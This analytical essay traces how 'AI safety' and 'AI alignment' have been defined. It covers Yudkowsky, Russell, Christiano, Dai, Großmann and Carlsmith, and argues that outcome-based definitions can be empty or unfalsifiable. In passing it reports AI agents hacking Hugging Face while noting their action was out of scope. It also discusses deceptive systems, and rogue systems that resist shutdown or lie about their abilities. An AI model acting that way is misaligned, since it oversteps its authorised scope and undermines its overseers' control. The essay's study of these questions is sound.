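# How broadly to define AI safety and AI alignment, and whether broad definitions hide disagreement

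## Where the terms came from and what a definition of a field does

AI safety and AI alignment are overlapping research fields concerned with harm from artificial intelligence. Nearly everyone in them could agree that they work on making AI safe, but their daily work may have almost nothing in common. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how a machine should reason about actions it could take but won't, and illustrated the difficulty with a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers to the requests that customers send to a language model. Both groups described their goal as alignment, so someone who sees the word in a grant call or a government strategy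 has to find out which kind of work the writer meant.

### The history of the two terms

An early label for this concern was "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used it to mean that AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals produce actions that benefit humans and do not harm them. His employer, the Singularity Institute, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The word "friendly" described outward behaviour, and Yudkowsky stressed that it implied no particular internal design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction for general readers, defined it more plainly as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humanity. Yudkowsky wrote that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers about which behaviours count as friendly,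 because one might imagine a machine that runs a city's traffic and another a machine that manages all the matter in a solar system. He was concerned about what researchers now call existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

In a timeline posted to the online thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the researcher davidad traced the term "alignment" to "the value alignment problem", a phrase in a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell wanted his colleagues to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". In a passage reproduced on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, he added that the problem needs a solution even for fairly unintelligent systems that operate among people. His essay for the online magazine Edge gives the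 example of a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and infers what the owner values, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell took the possibility of human extinction seriously, but he called household robots and self-driving cars the "much more immediate" reason for the research.

On 23 December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, who reserved the word "aligned" for "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". This definition covered only machines that nobody had yet built, so it was narrower than Russell's from about a month earlier, which covered any machine that has to act among people.

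The order in which people took up the term is davidad's own reconstruction, and he mentions a little-cited 2002 conference paper on "value alignment" that may or may not have influenced Russell. The period is fairly well established. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a conference paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment", also dates the earliest uses to between 2014 and 2017, in writing about highly advanced future systems, and dates the exact phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016. According to davidad, the term caught on in 2018, when a widely read newsletter and a web forum for researchers adopted it, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* followed in 2020.

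"AI safety" meanwhile acquired a wider meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covered only accidents, which it defined as unintended harmful behaviour that can result from flaws in a system's design. Its running example was an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to take a quicker route, or hide from people so that they cannot tell it about new messes. One of the paper's five problems was scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system on matters that people cannot practically check often. For example, the robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and it cannot ask the staff about every object. The paper set aside scenarios about superintelligent agents because accidents can happen without superintelligence and because such scenarios invite imprecise speculation.

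Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), suspects a further motive. In his essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026), he describes the adoption of "AI safety" around 2015 as an attempt to make concern about existential risk respectable by adding topics such as car crashes, and he cites *Concrete Problems* as an example. This is one participant's reading of other people's intentions, and the stated reason, precision, may have been the only one. The wider meaning did not displace the older one. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes AI safety as a field that focuses on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, yet it names *Concrete Problems*, which had set such scenarios aside, as the field's landmark paper.

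The meaning of "alignment" shifted most with the arrival of language models. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. Ouyang and colleagues called that training objective "misaligned" and corrected for it with human feedback. Contractors first wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The next stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which contractors ranked the model's outputs, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and the researchers trained the first model to produce outputs that the second scored highly. People preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had less than a hundredth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as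 often as GPT-3 did on TruthfulQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems).

Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They acknowledged that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but they expected it to help with those problems because several proposals for aligning such systems use RLHF as a building block. That expectation connects the new sense of "alignment" to the old one, but a person may accept the new sense without sharing the expectation.

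In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), Krueger recalls that a problem most AI researchers had dismissed became central to their work almost overnight, and that "alignment" came to mean getting language models to do what we want. The older question was how to get a system to *want* to do what we want. When a model fails because it lacks knowledge, that is an alignment failure only in the newer sense. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues more harshly that researchers who set out to prevent human extinction were now solving the old problem of building a product that people will pay for.

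By 2026, "AI safety" and "AI alignment" had partly exchanged connotations. Krueger reports that a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. His 2021 doctoral thesis had called "AI alignment" the term more specific to existential risk. As late as July 2023, Snoswell (2023), in *What is ‘AI alignment’?*, treated bias, misuse and labour exploitation as the concrete safety issues and alignment as Silicon Valley's speculative way of overlooking them. One conversation is weak evidence of a general change, and the exchange is certainly incomplete. Krueger finds people using "AI safety" both as shorthand for preventing extinction and for a much larger set of concerns, and Jha and colleagues list avoiding an AI takeover among the current meanings of "alignment".

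### Four ways to define a field

People outside AI define fields in at least four ways, and each has a counterpart in this history.

Medicine has an intended outcome, health. That outcome explains why people pay for the work, but it doesn't distinguish medicine from other fields, because sewers and seat belts also serve health and the engineers who design them are not physicians. "Friendly AI" also defined a field by its intended outcome. An example Yudkowsky devised for another purpose shows how much people can disagree while wanting the same outcome. On an imaginary planet, two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road people should drive on. Both want as few accidents as possible, but they disagree about which side produces fewer, which can be tested. Yudkowsky's point was that the shared aim is enough to specify a friendly traffic controller, because the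 facts determine the rest. But a "Society for Fewer Accidents" could also enrol every Dexter and every Sinister, and nobody could tell from its name which side of the road its members preferred.

Toxicologists study a property, the capacity of a substance to harm living things at a given dose. They can run the same tests on a rat poison and a heart drug, whether or not either should be sold. Soares and Fallenstein also treat alignment as a property, which a system has if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, although the word "beneficial" makes their definition depend partly on outcomes. For Ouyang and colleagues, the property is agreement with the user's intention. Such definitions are most useful when the property can be measured, and alignment is harder to measure than toxicity. Krueger calls this difficulty "the assurance problem". Developers shape a model by trial and error rather than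 writing its goals into it, so they have trouble telling whether they have succeeded. Interpretability research, which studies a trained model's internal workings to explain what it does, might help.

Statistics is defined by its methods, so a statistician may work on crop yields one year and elections the next. If methods defined alignment, the two research groups at the start of this section would belong to different fields. Soares and Fallenstein held that testing alone cannot justify confidence in a smarter-than-human system and that theory has to come first. Ouyang and colleagues valued their own work because it gave them quick empirical feedback on systems already in use.

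Fire protection includes sprinklers, building codes, alarms and evacuation drills, which draw on unrelated skills but all address the same threat. A definition by threat is only as good as its threat model, an account of where a harm would come from and how it would happen, detailed enough to suggest what would prevent it. Amodei and colleagues defined their subject this way when they limited it to accidents. This excluded deliberate harm, as well as privacy, security and fairness, though they strongly supported work on those three.

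Actual definitions mix the four. Jha and colleagues offer a simple way to separate them, at least for alignment. Alignment is a relation between two things, so they ask what someone wants to align and what they want to align it to. They call a high-level aim that answers both questions an alignment ideal.

### What people use a definition for

The most common use of a definition is to decide which work belongs to the field. Suppose a team reduces the number of false statements a chatbot makes. Ouyang and colleagues' standard counts this as alignment work because it includes truthfulness among the things a user implicitly wants. Soares and Fallenstein's definition excludes it because the term applies only to systems smarter than humans, which the chatbot is not. An organiser who has to accept or reject the team's paper needs a criterion that a stranger could check, and "contributes to a good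 future with AI" is very hard to check.

The same vague phrase is more useful for setting priorities. A health ministry that thought of medicine as whatever physicians do might never compare a new drug with a new sewer, even though the sewer might save more lives. Keeping the outcome in the definition allows that comparison. But the definition doesn't settle which option is better, and people who rank the options differently can all claim it supports their view.

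Choosing reviewers and allocating funding also require different definitions, although institutions often use one heading for both. A definition by method works well for choosing reviewers, because they need technical competence. A statistician can find the error in a crop study without knowing how to farm. But a funder who relied on the same definition would have no reason to prefer a cancer trial to a study of wine scores that used the same methods. Jha and colleagues propose separate reviewer pools and conferences for different alignment ideals, which would sort papers by aim. That should help reviewers judge whether a result matters. It would help them less in judging whether the result is correct, since researchers with the same aim may use very different techniques.

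The public needs a term it can understand without a glossary. In the thread where davidad posted his timeline, an economics teacher at Smith College preferred "AI safety" for undergraduates because newcomers find it far clearer. Specialists tend to want a term that is less ambiguous. Rob Bensinger, whom *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes, thought "AGI existential safety" was probably the most popular of the relatively unambiguous names for making the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, and was willing to use it until a better one turned up. He kept "AI alignment" for the technical side of producing good outcomes, but admitted that this conflicts with Russell's "value alignment" and with the "intent alignment" of Paul Christiano, a co-author of both *Concrete Problems* and the InstructGPT paper.

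A term causes problems when people move it from one use to another without saying so. Engineers can usefully tell each other "this model is aligned" to mean that raters liked its answers. Customers or legislators who hear the same thing from a company may take it as an assurance that the system can be trusted. Krueger complains that developers who call a model aligned mean only that it seems aligned to them, and that the common confusions about the word all make the situation look better than it is.

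## Defining alignment by good outcomes, and the objection that this is empty

Yudkowsky's *AI alignment* (2015) gives one of the field's broadest definitions of alignment, as the whole topic of how to develop advanced machines "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". The entry appeared on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. Yudkowsky began it in March 2015 and last revised it in January 2017, so the exact wording may date from any time in between. The wiki of LessWrong, a web forum, still gave the same definition in February 2025, in an entry also called *AI alignment*.

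Yudkowsky deliberately left the definition's two most important terms open, calling "advanced agent" and "good" "metasyntactic placeholders for complicated ideas still under debate". A person can therefore accept the definition without deciding whether a good outcome means that the AI's owners get what they ask for or that humanity as a whole does well.

Another reason Yudkowsky built the outcome into the definition was that he wanted researchers to treat good results as part of the job of building an advanced machine. He pointed out that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because keeping a bridge up is part of knowing how to build one. He thought the name "AI safety" understated how far the same should hold for AI. The comparison works well for failures that everyone recognises, such as a collapsed bridge, but people who accept his definition have yet to agree on what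 would count as a good outcome from AI.

In practice he applied the definition more narrowly than its wording might suggest. The accompanying outline, which the wiki entry reproduces, lists problems such as interruptibility (whether operators can stop a running system) and impact penalties (ways to discourage a system from changing more of the world than its task requires). Nearly all the items concern machine design or predictions about how advanced machines behave. But he stretched "AI alignment theory" to cover at least one question that isn't about design, namely how quickly an AI might gain ability once it crosses some threshold.

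### The objection from physics

The objection that such a definition covers too much came up in an argument about corrigibility, which Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described as roughly being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (Dai, 2018), he doubted that AI systems could learn corrigibility under Paul Christiano's plan to train them on small pieces of human judgement. In the comments under the post, he and Christiano found that they meant different things by "alignment".

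The case that exposed the difference was "mindcrime". Suppose an AI simulates minds in such detail that the simulated minds suffer, because it has not realised that its user would object. Dai asked whether this was a failure of alignment. Christiano thought it was a moral error by a system that was still trying to do what its user wanted, and he reserved "alignment" for the trying, which people now call intent alignment. Dai then suggested a more formal definition based on results. Imagine giving the system unlimited computing power, and compare what it would achieve with the best that physics allows:

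degree of alignment = value achieved with unlimited computing ÷ greatest value physically possible

Christiano replied that he disliked defining an aligned system as one that leads to good long-term outcomes when run, at least "as a way of carving out a set of research problems", because alignment would then include basically all research relevant to existential risk. He gave the example of research into whether high-energy physics could cause a catastrophe. If someone gave the findings to an advanced AI, it could avoid causing the catastrophe by accident. Under this definition, the physics research would count as alignment research because it would improve the outcome of running the AI.

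His complaint was that the definition is a poor tool for sorting research. The stronger charge, that the term is empty, takes a few more steps:

1. An outcome definition of a field admits any work that contributes to the outcome.
2. Almost any work may contribute to good outcomes from advanced AI.
3. A term that excludes almost nothing cannot mark out a research problem.
4. Therefore "AI alignment", when defined by good outcomes, is an empty term.

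### Whether the definition admits whatever contributes

People usually classify research by its aim. A physicist who measures particle collisions to understand particles is doing physics, even if her results one day keep an AI from a disastrous experiment. Classifying research by its actual contribution would also give strange results when research fails. If a team spent five years on a way to make AI systems accept shutdown and found that it didn't work, then by that standard the team would never have worked on alignment, and no one could have known this until the five years were over.

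But aims are easy to declare. The physicist could read Christiano's example, decide that she wants her measurements to help future machines avoid catastrophes, and carry on with the same experiments. A chip manufacturer could say, perhaps sincerely, that faster chips will lead to a better future with AI. A definition that relied on aims alone would have to include the work of both.

Yudkowsky's wording also restricts the topic to how to *develop* the machines, which excludes half of Christiano's example. Measuring particle collisions is not part of developing an AI, but making sure that the AI has the measurements before it starts running experiments arguably is, just as giving a new pilot the right charts is part of training a pilot. Issa Rice and a co-author proposed a definition that is tighter on this point, which the co-author quotes in a comment on *Don't call it AI alignment*. It covers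 the technical problem of how to "design, train, inspect, and test" highly capable systems so that they produce all and only the outcomes their creators want. This still defines alignment by outcomes, though they are the outcomes the creators want rather than good ones, and the four verbs make it fairly clear which people are doing the work.

Yudkowsky weakened his own restriction when he included forecasts of how fast an AI might gain ability. Forecasting isn't developing, and he seems to have included it because the forecasts would help developers. Christiano objected to including topics for this kind of reason, but he made a similar allowance in the same discussion. He said forecasting is also a relevant subproblem for his own, narrower sense of alignment, because knowing more about how AI develops makes the narrower problem easier to solve.

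His remark points to a weakness in the objection. If anything that helps a goal counts as work on it, even narrow goal-based definitions become very broad. Under a definition limited to what AI systems are trying to do, for example, faster chips would count as alignment work because they help researchers run experiments. The excess breadth comes from counting everything that helps, and a person can drop that rule while still defining alignment by good outcomes.

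### Whether almost anything may contribute

Almost anything may contribute to good outcomes from advanced AI, but a field defined by a goal need not include everything that contributes to it. Sewers and seat belts contribute to health, for example, but are not considered part of medicine.

The comparison with medicine helps the outcome definition less than it first appears to. Medical schools, licences and patients set medicine's boundaries, rather than the idea of health, and alignment had very little like them when Yudkowsky wrote his entry. Public health is a closer match because people define it largely by its outcome, the health of populations. Its practitioners include epidemiologists, sanitary engineers and lawyers who draft tobacco regulations. Such a wide definition is workable because a department's yearly budget and list of programmes settle most of the questions the definition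 leaves open.

A defender could also replace "may contribute" with "would contribute a great deal". The definition would then exclude most things, probably including research on high-energy catastrophes, since few people think such a catastrophe is among the likelier ways for advanced AI to go wrong. But the boundary would depend on each person's estimate of what helps. Under the same definition, someone who expects interpretability to reveal a machine's real goals would treat it as central to alignment, while someone who expects it to reveal nothing useful would leave it out.

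Dai's formula can be read as another way to shrink the list. With unlimited computing, a system could work through every possible theory of physics, so research in physics would no longer improve its score. Only faults that more computing could not fix would count against it. Christiano objected that a real system with limited computing might do great damage because it misunderstands people, and its score would not show this. A plan to copy human brains in perfect detail and run the copies at enormous speed could also score very well, though it looked quite unlike any approach he considered promising. Dai answered that Christiano's own definition also ignored practical limits, and that they could agree on the ideal case and then coin a phrase like "feasibly aligned" for the real one. Christiano was willing to call the ideal case "asymptotically aligned", but he wanted to keep the unqualified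 word "aligned" for systems as people actually build them.

The exchange shows how hard it is to repair an outcome definition by idealising. The idealisation excludes physics from the subject by assuming away ignorance, but this also excludes a machine's ignorance of what people want, which is one of the things alignment researchers worry about.

### Whether a term this wide can still be useful

Yudkowsky described his term as "overarching", and people use overarching terms without expecting guidance from them. "Transport", for example, covers both shipping law and bicycle design. The word is useful for naming a ministry or labelling a library shelf, but it doesn't help an engineer design a gearbox. Yudkowsky's entry similarly served as the top page for a collection of articles. A term can therefore fail to mark out a research problem without being empty of meaning.

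Confusion starts when people use the name of a category of topics as the name of a problem. Researchers talk about solving alignment, though nobody talks about solving transport, and Yudkowsky himself called alignment a problem. Dai gave Christiano an example from Christiano's own writing, which said roughly that many people favour a certain approach to alignment. Readers who had learned the word from MIRI would think the approach was meant to address far more than Christiano had in mind. Dai suggested that he choose a less overloaded word or add disclaimers everywhere. Christiano said he was open to explaining the term more often, but he had little evidence that anyone apart from Dai read it so broadly.

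Neither Christiano nor Dai had a precise alternative. Christiano conceded that his own definition was "clearly imprecise", like everyone else's, and thought that precise definitions would be easier to write after more progress on the problem itself. Dai replied that it is hard to contribute to progress while confused about what the words mean. Yudkowsky's definition also uses placeholders for the hard words, leaving them to be defined later. This is a smaller problem if Christiano is right about the order, and a bigger one if Dai is right, because a newcomer would then have to fill them in before starting work.

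### Keeping attention on what matters

Defenders of a broad definition worry that a precise technical target is at best a measurable proxy for what researchers really care about, and that over the years researchers may come to care about the proxy instead. A definition that mentions the outcome reminds them to ask whether their results would make any difference when someone switches on a very powerful AI system.

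Rob Bensinger made a moderate version of this argument in the discussion under Dai's post, using a narrower definition of alignment. He defined it as finding a way to use very capable systems for some ambitious purposes without inadvertently causing anything terrible by the operator's own standards. This left out disagreements between people over values. But he insisted that calling a system "aligned" should still imply something about how prone it is to catastrophic accidents. If developers make a foolish mistake by their own values, he argued, an aligned system should not automatically turn it into a catastrophe.

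Christiano tested this with a list of awkward cases. In one, a person credibly threatens to blow up the world, and the AI gives in although its operators would on reflection call that a mistake. In another, the AI makes a binding bargain with a competitor that its operators would eventually regret. Christiano considered none of the cases on the list alignment problems. He argued that people will face them whether or not they build an AI, and that the techniques for solving them probably have little to do with the techniques for building an AI that won't kill everyone. An AI may well solve some of them, just as it may prove P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, but that would not make them or the conjecture alignment problems. Another participant, writing as zhukeepa, had classified every case on the list as an alignment failure because he expected an AI with good intentions to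 make such mistakes by default.

Their different uses of the word reflected different predictions. Christiano thought that a capable system could avoid most such disasters without deep wisdom, since it takes little philosophy to notice that a promise binding all of one's future behaviour is serious and to consult someone first. Zhukeepa thought that a system that was bad at working out what is right would be catastrophic even if it meant well and accepted correction. If zhukeepa is right, the case for keeping outcomes in the definition is much stronger, because a field that studied only good intentions would miss a likely source of disaster.

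The critics also answer that putting several problems under one broad heading can easily make them all seem urgent when the argument for urgency covers only one. The usual case for alignment research is that a powerful machine that works against its operators would soon cause a disaster. This argument doesn't support research on bargaining or the ethics of simulated minds, which may be just as valuable but needs its own justification. Christiano also pointed out that if "alignment" included all these problems, he would need another word for the problem of building an AI that is trying to do the right thing.

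The critics seem to have the stronger case here. Researchers can state the good outcome as their purpose, as oncologists do with survival, and use narrower words for the parts of the job. The defenders are right on their main point, that someone must keep checking those parts against the purpose, but researchers can do this without defining "alignment" by the outcome. Yudkowsky's definition did not stop many engineers from coming to use "aligned" for models whose answers raters like.

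### Three things "empty" can mean

People who call an outcome definition empty may mean that it excludes nothing, that it doesn't specify a method, or that nobody could oppose it. These charges are independent. For example, defining a field as research to stop earthquakes from killing people doesn't specify a method, since seismologists and bricklayers could both take part, and nobody is in favour of deaths in earthquakes. Yet the definition excludes nearly all research. Showing that a definition leaves the method open, or that everyone approves of its goal, therefore doesn't show that it excludes nothing.

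Yudkowsky's definition of alignment, as he worded it, does exclude some things. It excludes vaccine research and asteroid tracking, however much these help humanity survive. It also excludes spam filters, which are not advanced in the relevant sense, and work on making machines more capable by people who have no interest in what the machines will then do. The objection that the definition excludes nothing is correct about a looser version that people often slip into using, on which alignment is whatever helps AI go well. It is also partly correct about Yudkowsky's own version, because "good" and "advanced" are placeholders, so two people who disagree about a borderline project, such as the training of InstructGPT, cannot settle the matter by rereading the definition.

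The definition does not specify a method. Soares and Fallenstein's theoretical agenda fits it, and so does hiring contractors to rank a chatbot's answers, provided the people hiring them expect this to help with more advanced systems later. This may not be a fault, since many respectable names for research also leave the method open. "Cancer research", for example, covers both surgery trials and the genetics of yeast. The omission matters most when readers expect to learn about method, as a programme committee does when it looks for reviewers, or as Christiano's readers did when they read "approach to alignment".

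The objection that nobody could oppose alignment in Yudkowsky's sense is true of the goal, but people can still oppose the research. No one advocates building advanced machines that produce bad outcomes, so a company that declares itself in favour of alignment in this sense tells its customers nothing. Snoswell, however, regarded alignment as a speculative distraction from present harms, and he did not want a bad future. Someone who thinks nobody should ever build such machines would also reject a field defined as the study of how to develop them. (Defenders of a harm-prevention definition of AI safety make a similar reply when critics call it trivial.) A declaration of support for the goal is therefore no evidence that someone approves of any particular piece of work.

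### Judging a system by how things turned out

Using outcomes to judge whether a particular machine is aligned, rather than to decide what belongs in a field, raises a problem of timing, because the outcomes are known only later. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, separates two uses of "misaligned". Some people mean that a system departs from a specified target, such as the user's intentions. Others call a system misaligned because of the harm it led to. He argues that if harm is itself the proof, misalignment risks becoming a catch-all explanation for failure that nobody can test independently.

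Appealing to intentions doesn't remove the difficulty, because an intention may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence the user expected or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Someone who can choose among these after the event can describe almost any harm as unintended.

Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, in 2000. Researchers at Google actually published the design in 2017. In the example, the system's operators want a better way for computers to process text, and the system gives them one. By the intentions and knowledge of the time, it does what an aligned system should do. But if Transformers later contribute to severe harm to society, anyone who judges alignment by eventual consequences has to say that the system was misaligned.

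If the example continues, the verdict on the system changes twice. Translation improves during the 2000s, and the system looks aligned. Then the harm occurs, and it looks misaligned. Decades later, descendants of the same design help to cure a group of diseases, the benefit outweighs the harm, and it looks aligned again. Yet the operators may have switched the machine off in 2001. Großmann notes that a standard based on consequences leaves the time horizon unclear, and no cutoff date seems better than the others. It is also unclear how much of the result to attribute to the machine. People would probably have invented the Transformer in 2017 anyway, so the machine's contribution may have been to bring everything forward by seventeen years.

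This is why Großmann says that misalignment becomes difficult to falsify. If "misaligned" means that running the system leads to a bad outcome at some time, a bad outcome would prove the claim, but no observation could refute it, because an outcome that hasn't happened by 2030 may still happen by 2060. The claim that a system is aligned has the opposite problem, since one bad outcome would refute it but no number of good years could prove it. A critic can make the claim of misalignment falsifiable by naming the harms and a deadline in advance, such as deaths within ten years, but the choice of ten years is arbitrary.

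Großmann takes his remedy from negligence law, where courts are supposed to judge an action by what people could have known at the time, and a bad result alone does not prove negligence. He says evaluators should similarly judge alignment against a target set beforehand. He observes that recent working definitions from OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, already treat unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment even when it causes no harm.

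He cites METR's investigation of the 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR called the attack a misalignment incident. The agents had recognised that the attack was unintended. One wrote that it was "outside intended scope", but then argued for continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. METR's description would still be correct if the attack had failed and harmed nobody.

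Yudkowsky's own entry suggests a similar repair. Its opening line describes alignment as creating systems "such that running them is a good idea", and people can judge whether something is a good idea before they know how it turns out. Refusing to bet one's house on a horse is sensible even if the horse wins. But a deceptive system might give its developers every reason to think that running it was a good idea. If the standard were based on what the developers knew, the system would count as aligned while it plotted against them. Großmann's version avoids this mistake because it fixes only the target in advance. Investigators may discover years later that the system was not pursuing that target, in which case it was misaligned all along, even if the developers could not be blamed for negligence.

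Hindsight can still affect the evaluation after the target is fixed. In another of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction for a treatment, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same assistance could now help someone build a weapon. If the target was to avoid helping with weapons, whether the system met it depends on a pathogen that may not have existed when the system did the work. Evaluators would therefore also have to fix the state of knowledge against which they judge the system.

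Bad outcomes are evidence of misalignment, but defining alignment by outcomes overstates how strong that evidence is. Suppose half of all systems of a certain kind are misaligned by a standard fixed in advance, and that 60% of the misaligned systems and 20% of the aligned ones cause a serious accident. An accident then raises the probability that a given system is misaligned from 50% to 75%, which is a good reason to inspect it. Defining alignment by outcomes sets the 20% to zero by stipulation, so an accident raises the probability to 100% without any inspection.

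An outcome definition can also settle by definition a question that people want to argue about. Großmann claims that alignment is not sufficient for safety, because systems that each do what their operators want may still damage society together, for instance through competition. Someone could investigate that claim, but the outcome definition makes it a contradiction, since machines that damage society when run would not count as aligned. He also quotes a 2026 statement in which MIRI calls for a halt to AI development until somebody has solved the alignment problem. If solving it means knowing how to build machines that produce good outcomes when run, the advice about when to run them is close to a truism, and readers can dispute only the demand to stop developing them in the meantime. If solving it means getting machines to try to do what their operators want, readers can also ask whether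 that would be enough to make resuming development safe.

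## Narrower definitions of alignment and what they leave out

Christiano published his narrower definition in April 2018. An AI system A is aligned with an operator H, he wrote, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Under this definition, the alignment problem is the problem of building powerful systems that are aligned with their operators. He compared an aligned system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant may still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned, because Christiano used "aligned" to describe the assistant's motives, not the assistant's knowledge or ability.

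### Intent alignment and outcome alignment

The phrase "what H wants" has two readings. Suppose A goes to buy apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. On what philosophers call the *de re* ("about the thing") reading, A is aligned only if it is trying to get the particular thing H wants, which is oranges, so A is not aligned. On the *de dicto* ("about what is said") reading, A is aligned if it is trying to get whatever H wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is. Christiano intended the *de dicto* reading, so for him A is aligned even though it is buying apples.

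Unlike intent alignment, outcome alignment requires a system's effects to be good, regardless of its motives. A system that means well but gives a patient the wrong medicine has intent alignment without outcome alignment. The reverse is true of a system that tries to sabotage a dam and accidentally repairs it.

Christiano left out the further problems that a broader definition includes, such as an AI's moral and psychological errors, because he thought many of them were much less urgent and expected them to need totally different techniques. Defenders of his definition support the claim about urgency by dividing building AI that does what people want into motivation and competence. A well-motivated system of limited competence will make mistakes, but it has reason to ask before doing anything irreversible and to accept correction afterwards, whereas a highly competent system with the wrong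 motives has reason to prevent correction. This is a prediction about how disasters happen, and Christiano's own list of things an aligned system might do wrong includes a serious exception, which is building an unaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one.

Critics worry that the definition is too permissive. A system might try to work out what a woman wants by watching her, but rely on bad assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. It could then form an entirely wrong picture of what she wants and act on it through an elaborate plan. One could say that the system is trying to do what she wants but is mistaken, or that it is pursuing something else altogether, and the critics see no clear line between the two.

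Christiano's account supplies part of a test, because he expected an aligned system to try to find out what its operator wants. He expected it to decide whether to ask if the operator wants apples or oranges by weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be. A system that carried on despite the woman's protests would not be behaving this way. But the test is useful only if she finds out about the plan in time to protest.

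The word "trying" is also hard to apply to a machine. Christiano thought it was a mistake to infer a system's motives from the objective its developers trained it on. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible. If a program is too simple to recognise its operator, it may not even make sense to ask whether it is trying to do what the operator wants.

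### What it would take to solve the problem

Defining an aligned system does not settle when the alignment problem would count as solved, especially if many developers are building many systems. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases his answer on two goals, which he calls Safety and Benefits.

He uses Safety to mean only avoiding a "loss of control", in which rogue AI systems become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead. A system has gone rogue if it seeks power when neither its user nor its designer intended it to, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or ignoring instructions. Benefits means access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, which he defines as AI vastly better than human experts at almost every cognitive task. Only access is required, so people who could use the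 AI to cure cancer but choose not to still have Benefits.

Carlsmith sees the core of the problem in the fact that going after the benefits can lead to a loss of control. People have solved it, in his sense, once they have done four things:

1. They have avoided a loss of control.
2. They have gained access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.
3. They have built superintelligent AI agents.
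4. They have become able to elicit the agents' main beneficial capabilities safely, which means getting the work the agents would do if they tried their hardest to do it as desired.

The last two conditions distinguish solving the problem from other ways of not failing. People *avoid* the problem as long as they build no superintelligent agents, as is the case now. They *handle* it if they build the agents without disaster but can safely use them only for a few purposes, such as mathematical research. In either case they might still get the benefits in other ways, perhaps from narrower AI tools or enhanced human minds. Carlsmith calls safety without the benefits "costly non-failure", and he thinks people should accept it if they must.

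This definition is partly about outcomes, but it specifies which ones, so it is much less open to the charge of emptiness than "good outcomes" is. It does not mention the agents' motives, and for this reason he called it "somewhat deviant" in earlier notes, also titled *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*. Under this definition, people who controlled their superintelligent agents and got useful work out of them would have solved the alignment problem even if the agents shared none of their values.

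Carlsmith also declines five more exacting standards. "Safety at all scales" would require that people be able to progress safely to the most powerful AI anyone could ever build. He thinks the first superintelligent systems should help with that, and that if they failed, humans planning today would not have done better. "Fully competitive safety" would require safe methods that let their users keep up with even the most reckless developers, whereas he asks only that the methods be competitive enough with those of actual rivals to prevent a loss of control. He regards "permanent safety", a guarantee that no loss of control will ever happen, as an attempt to control the future too much.

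Carlsmith does not even require "near-term safety", which would cover roughly the first few decades after superintelligence arrives, for the alignment problem to count as solved. So one developer might solve it while another developer's rogue system was about to take over. He accepts this odd result because he wants to focus on the technical work and thinks it fits ordinary usage: "aligning your superintelligence is one thing, doing stuff with it is another".

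The remaining standard, "complete alignment", would require AI systems to fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. The traditional argument for it is that a superintelligence will pursue its long-term goals to the extreme and let nobody correct it, so even slightly wrong goals would produce a future of almost no value. Carlsmith does not assume any of this. He thinks that developers can probably limit what a system can do, that motives resembling rules (such as a refusal to lie) may restrain it, and that people should not give up on being able to correct it or shut it down. If he is wrong about all three, meeting his own definition would require complete alignment too.

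### "Solved" as a condition for resuming development

The choice among these standards has practical consequences when policy depends on it. MIRI's call for a halt until the alignment problem is solved does not define "solved", although the definition would determine when laboratories could resume work.

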